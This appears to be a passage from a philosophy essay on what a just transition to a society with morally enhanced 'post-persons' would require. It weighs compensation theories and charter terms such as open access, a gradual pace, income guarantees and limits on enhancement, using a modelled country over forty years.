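Voters would have decided whether to free a companion or pay a worker, but nobody would have asked them whether human beings should dwindle, so it would be misleading to say that humanity had chosen this outcome. Even if they had been asked and most had said yes, the driver could still object that they had no right to answer for him.

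One way to lower the risk would be to let humans govern Earth and digital minds govern themselves elsewhere. The Cherokee also had a guaranteed territory, and they lost it when settlers wanted the land. Bostrom and Shulman point out that even within the solar system, almost all resources lie beyond Earth, so digital minds might have less reason to want people's homes than Georgians had to want Cherokee farms. But a society that controlled those resources could soon become too strong for anyone on Earth to resist if it later decided to take Earth too.

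## What terms would a just transition need?

Most changes in the law leave somebody worse off. When a country phases out coal, miners lose their jobs and the owners of power stations lose their investments. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about what a government owes these people. Their theories are a reasonable place to start, although nobody developed them for a society where post-persons outrank ordinary persons.

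### What does a government owe the losers?

The legal economist Louis Kaplow thinks the government often owes nothing to people who lose from a change in the law. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like any other uncertainty, and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) gives the example that people will build too many houses on flood plains if the government pays everyone whose house floods, but will build fewer or insure them if it doesn't. Similarly, a factory owner who expects compensation for every new pollution rule has little reason to prepare for one.

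Kaplow also considers appeals to people's expectations circular, because what compensation people can reasonably expect depends on their government's existing policy. So expectations can't settle which policy a government should have.

This approach suits the driver's savings. If he put them all into a taxi licence that enhanced competitors then made worthless, he took a risk he could have avoided. It doesn't suit his status, which he can't spread over several investments and no insurer could replace. Much of Kaplow's analysis also assumes that the reform is good. He points out that relief does good when it blunts a bad reform, and the question in dispute is whether creating post-persons would be good. But the driver could use Kaplow's suggestion that gains deserve the same analysis as losses. A government that considered compensating the driver should then also consider taxing the engineer's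 gain.

The philosopher Alexander Brown would give the driver more. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, he argues that an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if the agency had taken charge of the matter and was responsible for creating the expectation. In one English case, a woman used council payments to employ her son as a carer, which the council's policy normally ruled out. The council knew for about a year and did nothing, then gave her four weeks' notice that the arrangement would end. An ombudsman found that she and her son had a legitimate expectation about his job. Brown holds that such an agency ought to do what it led people to expect unless something more important prevents it. If something does, he leaves open whether the agency owes them compensation, an apology or just an early warning.

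If the hospital had told the driver that livers went to whoever had waited longest, he would have a claim against it even if the old rule turned out to be unjust, because Brown doesn't require an expectation to be just. But no agency ever assured him that nobody would outrank him. A government can also avoid responsibility for an expectation by warning people that the rules may change, for instance in a leaflet to every household. Such a warning might end the driver's claim to his place in the queue, but could hardly affect his right not to die in an experiment.

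Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, rejects both approaches, along with theories based on property and on justice, because they tend either to protect people's old position completely or to leave people to bear every loss themselves. In *Legal Transitions without Legitimate Expectations* (2020), he objects that some expectation theories don't require anybody to have expected anything, which makes it unclear what the claim is based on. The driver's baby daughter illustrates the difficulty, since she has no expectations about medical research, yet researchers may not use her.

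Green would weigh reasons of well-being and fairness case by case, and would mainly give people the time and abilities they need to adapt. In *Strategies and policies for ‘just transitions’ away from fossil fuels* (Climate Policy, 2019), he and Ajay Gambhir sort the available help into compensation, exemption from new rules, help with adjusting, and a fuller package that can include counselling, local investment and new work of similar social standing. They think other transitions could use the same kinds of help.

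This package would serve the bus driver well if he lost his job to enhanced drivers. But a miner who retrains as an electrician is still his neighbours' moral equal, and the driver might not be. If the driver's moral status had fallen below the engineer's, retraining would not restore it unless it included enhancement.

### A country over forty years

Suppose a country of ten million people, all voting adults for simplicity, permits enhancement. 2% of them are enhanced by the tenth year and 60% by the fortieth, and an enhanced person pays five times as much tax as an ordinary one.

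| Year | Enhanced people | Share of voters | Share of taxes paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 200,000 | 2% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.5 million | 15% | 47% |
| 30 | 3.5 million | 35% | 73% |
| 40 | 6 million | 60% | 88% |

If the number of enhanced people grows steadily within each decade, they start paying most of the taxes in about year 21 but become a majority of voters only in year 36. They could also gain control of the courts before they are a majority of voters. Suppose the highest court has eleven judges, one of whom retires every two years, and that from year 12 the best candidate for each vacancy is enhanced. By year 22, six of the eleven judges are enhanced, although ordinary people still outnumber enhanced people by more than four to one.

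In the first decade, while ordinary people hold nearly all the power, they draw up a charter. They can choose from six terms.

### Open access

Many people would first demand that enhancement be available to anyone who wants it. People who couldn't get it might be shut out of the most productive parts of the economy. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) calls such people "the newly disabled".

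Buchanan and his co-authors propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation to deal with inventions that spread too slowly because a patent keeps the price high. It would first warn the patent holder privately, then publicly. If that failed, it could authorise countries to license other firms to make the product for one to ten years. The patent holder would get a fair price, between nothing and the monopoly price. An assembly of perhaps 32 members would decide, with eight each from rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovating firms. Immediate action would need a large majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups, so drug companies couldn't block it alone.

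Suppose a company charges £200,000 for a treatment that costs £10,000 to provide. Competition might bring the price down to £15,000, which the driver could borrow. But competition would not help him if the obstacle was a shortage of surgeons, or if the treatment worked only before birth. Buchanan and his co-authors accept this limit and would have the institute act only where licensing would remove the obstacle.

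Even if efforts to widen access to enhancement succeeded, they would make life harder for people who refused it. If cheap treatment brought 60% of the population to enhancement by year 20, refusers would become a minority long before the country had adapted its institutions to them.

The offer might also get worse with time. *Weak transhumanism* otherwise allows only moderate steps, but it makes an exception for people who have fallen behind and want to catch up all at once. They would first go through an assessment like those some countries require for voluntary euthanasia, because they might not survive the treatment psychologically. The driver could accept a modest improvement in year 10, but by year 40 he might have to choose between staying as he was and having a treatment that could leave a different person in his body.

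Open access would start to depend on the goodwill of enhanced taxpayers in about year 21, when they would be covering most of any subsidy. They might gladly pay for their own relatives. But each newly enhanced person would compete with them for work, so they might use safety as a pretext for longer waiting lists.

### A gradual pace

Rakić calls a slow arrival of enhanced beings a "pragmatic solution" but doesn't say how slow it should be. *Weak transhumanism* proposes a more definite timetable. Society would take one moderate step per generation, after a democratic decision, and could stop at any stage. If the only available step were radical, society should not take it.

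This could be very slow. If each step raised some ability by 10% and the country took one step every 25 years, starting now, doubling the ability would take eight steps and nearly two centuries. By year 40, after two steps, enhanced citizens would be 21% above where they began, and hardly anyone would think that made them a new kind of being. At this pace, the country would probably have no post-persons within the driver's lifetime, which would protect him more than most of the charter could.

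Keeping to the pace would be difficult while rival countries went faster. Each step would also make it harder for ordinary people to stop the process. At the vote in year 25, they would be three-quarters of the electorate and could refuse. In year 50, enhanced voters would decide, and they would judge what counted as moderate relative to their own enhanced abilities. *Weak transhumanism* grants that a group like the Amish might refuse every step and end up far behind, but replies that no society can wait until everyone agrees.

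It also argues that waiting a generation between steps would keep society from coming to rely on enhancement. That seems too hopeful, because smartphones went from a novelty to a near necessity in about ten years.

A slow transition gives people time to see how enhanced people behave, but that early behavior may mislead them. In year 10, enhanced people would be only 2% of the population and would depend on everyone else's goodwill, so they would have strong reason to be considerate. Their conduct then would be weak evidence of how they would act as a majority. Kaplow observes that delaying a reform forever would be ideal if the reform were harmful and absurd if it were valuable. A country that doesn't know whether its reform is harmful or valuable can reasonably go slowly, but it shouldn't treat ten peaceful years as proof that the reform is safe.

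### A right to stay as one is

A charter could forbid employers, insurers and officials to penalise anyone for refusing enhancement, but it would be hard to decide what counts as a penalty. Suppose ordinary drivers have a serious crash every two million miles and enhanced drivers every twenty million. A bus company that hires only enhanced drivers isn't punishing anyone for his beliefs, and parents would want the safer drivers. If an ordinary driver had a right to keep his job, more passengers would die in crashes. He could more reasonably claim his old wages for some years and help finding other work, as Green and Gambhir's miners might.

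The driver has a better case for exemption where his refusal endangers nobody. The country could let him keep his separate household bills instead of the nightly contract. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* supports some exemptions of this kind, because people who complied with an old rule would bear the burden of adjusting to a new one, while society would gain only what the new rule added to the old. Exemptions place little burden on society when they expire with the people who hold them, but the driver's daughter would still need the old bills for decades after he died.

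American law requires "reasonable accommodation" for people with disabilities, and Buchanan and his co-authors suggest that unenhanced people might need something comparable. What is reasonable depends on the cost and on who judges. In year 10, almost everyone would use the ordinary bills, and no one would consider them a concession. By year 40, they would be a special service for four million people. Enhanced taxpayers would cover 88% of the cost, and an enhanced majority would decide whether the service was still worth the money.

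### A minimum of income and safety

Suppose the charter gives every ordinary person £12,000 a year. In year 10, this costs £118 billion. Ordinary people pay most of it to one another, but each enhanced person still contributes about £54,000. By year 40, only four million people receive the payment, so the total falls to £48 billion and each enhanced person contributes about £7,000. The guarantee therefore becomes cheaper for each enhanced person as enhanced people become more powerful. They could repeal it by an ordinary vote from year 36, so it would still depend on their goodwill, but keeping it would require little.

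The sum would have to rise with average income. If the economy grew by 4% a year, average income would be nearly five times as high by year 40. If the sum rose only with the price of food and clothes, the driver could eat as well as before but could no longer rent a flat anywhere near his grandchildren.

A guaranteed minimum of safety would be simpler to write. The law would forbid experiments on ordinary people without their consent, whatever the benefit. Hospitals could reserve livers for ordinary patients in proportion to their numbers, which would mean 98% in year 10 and 40% in year 40. Officials could apply both rules without deciding who had the higher status, which is a great advantage if nobody can tell who does. But the sacrifices required could grow without limit. Seven thousand pounds a year is easy to give up, but an enhanced mother whose son was dying might find it intolerable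 that the law forbade the one experiment that could save him.

### Rights that a majority can't repeal

The country could put these guarantees in its constitution and require the support of two-thirds of voters to change them. If the enhanced share kept growing at the rate of the fourth decade, enhanced voters would reach two-thirds in about year 43. This requirement would protect ordinary people for seven years longer than a simple majority would, and a three-quarters requirement would protect them for ten years longer.

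In practice the constitution would depend on goodwill much sooner, because enhanced judges would form a majority on the court by year 22 and could reinterpret provisions they couldn't amend. The charter could reserve six seats for ordinary judges, which would keep their majority as long as others obeyed them, but their enhanced colleagues could out-argue them on any point of law. The six might do best to stick to the plain words of the charter even when they can't rebut a colleague's argument, although people don't usually choose judges for this quality.

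Rights can also fail while the constitution's text and the court stay the same. Enhanced officials might start to coordinate hospitals, ports and the power supply among themselves, through institutions too complicated for ordinary people to take part in, like those Douglas imagines. The driver would still vote for Parliament, but its members would be debating matters the officials had already settled. Nobody would have broken the constitution, so the six judges might have nothing to rule on.

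A guarantor outside the country could help if it were strong and mostly unenhanced. But it would face the same changes at home, and by year 40 it might be neither strong nor mostly unenhanced.

### A limit on what anyone may create

Agar wants people to avoid actions that risk creating post-persons, and Sparrow calls Agar's conclusion that there might be good reasons for this "eminently sensible". Since nobody can say where a higher status would begin, a legal limit would have to refer to ability instead. It might use the distinction Agar draws in *Truly Human Enhancement*, where he accepts moderate enhancements, which leave people within or just beyond what is now possible for human beings, and rejects radical ones.

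The limit would deny the engineer something she may badly want, to guard against a danger that may not exist. If Buchanan is right about moral status, the limit would not protect anyone from losing rank, though it could still prevent some large differences in power. It would also have to stop already enhanced people from enhancing themselves further, and from year 36 they could repeal it by vote.

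Buchanan, Cole and Keohane doubt that prohibitions of this sort would work. They are discussing technologies that increase unjust inequality, but their reasons also apply here. Nobody can predict where a line of research will lead, so a ban may block valuable discoveries, and research banned in one place tends to move to another. They think a worldwide ban is conceivable but unlikely in the foreseeable future.

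If Agar is right that protection depends on rank, a foreign laboratory could undermine this term. The driver would be outranked as soon as the laboratory created a post-person, however carefully his own country had kept to the limit. The term would therefore depend on other countries' goodwill from the start. Most other bans do some good even if other countries ignore them. A country that closes its asbestos factories, for example, has cleaner air in its own towns.

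### Which terms answer Agar?

If everyone keeps the charter, then in year 40 the driver still has his £12,000, his old bills, his vote and a court that will hear him, and no researcher may touch him. If Buchanan is right, he has lost little that anyone owed him. The charter protects the claims he still has against violation, and the guaranteed income, the right to stay unenhanced and the entrenched constitution are all designed for that purpose.

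Agar's orderly transition already excludes that danger. His objection is about ordinary persons' claims lapsing, and a better court can't protect a claim that no longer exists. Limiting the creation of enhanced beings would prevent the lapse, and a gradual pace would delay it. Open access would help an ordinary person only if he accepted the treatment and remained the same person afterward.

If the driver's moral protection lapsed, a legal guarantee of safety would still forbid researchers to use him, so he would be as safe as before. But the mother whose son is dying would then have a serious complaint. On Agar's view, the law denies her son, a post-person, something morality would allow him, for the sake of someone who counts for less. A charter that kept ordinary people safe would therefore wrong post-persons.

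There may be a way round this, because people can give up their own claims. A patient at the top of the list for a liver may let someone else have it. The country could require everyone who wanted enhancement to promise beforehand never to accept a benefit that depended on sacrificing an ordinary person, whatever their own status turned out to be. The engineer could hardly complain later if the law held her to it. The driver's claim against her would rest on her promise, so it would survive a fall in his rank. On Brown's theory, ordinary people would also have a legitimate expectation if a health agency deliberately assured them that it would never use them, even if the assurance gave them more than justice required. Weightier considerations could still override that expectation.

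The promise would bind only those who made it. If one in three of the enhanced people in year 40 had been born enhanced, two million of them would never have promised anything. Their parents could not give up their claims for them, just as the driver could not give up his daughter's. The country could ask them to promise at eighteen, but some would refuse, and by then enhanced voters would decide what happened to those who refused.
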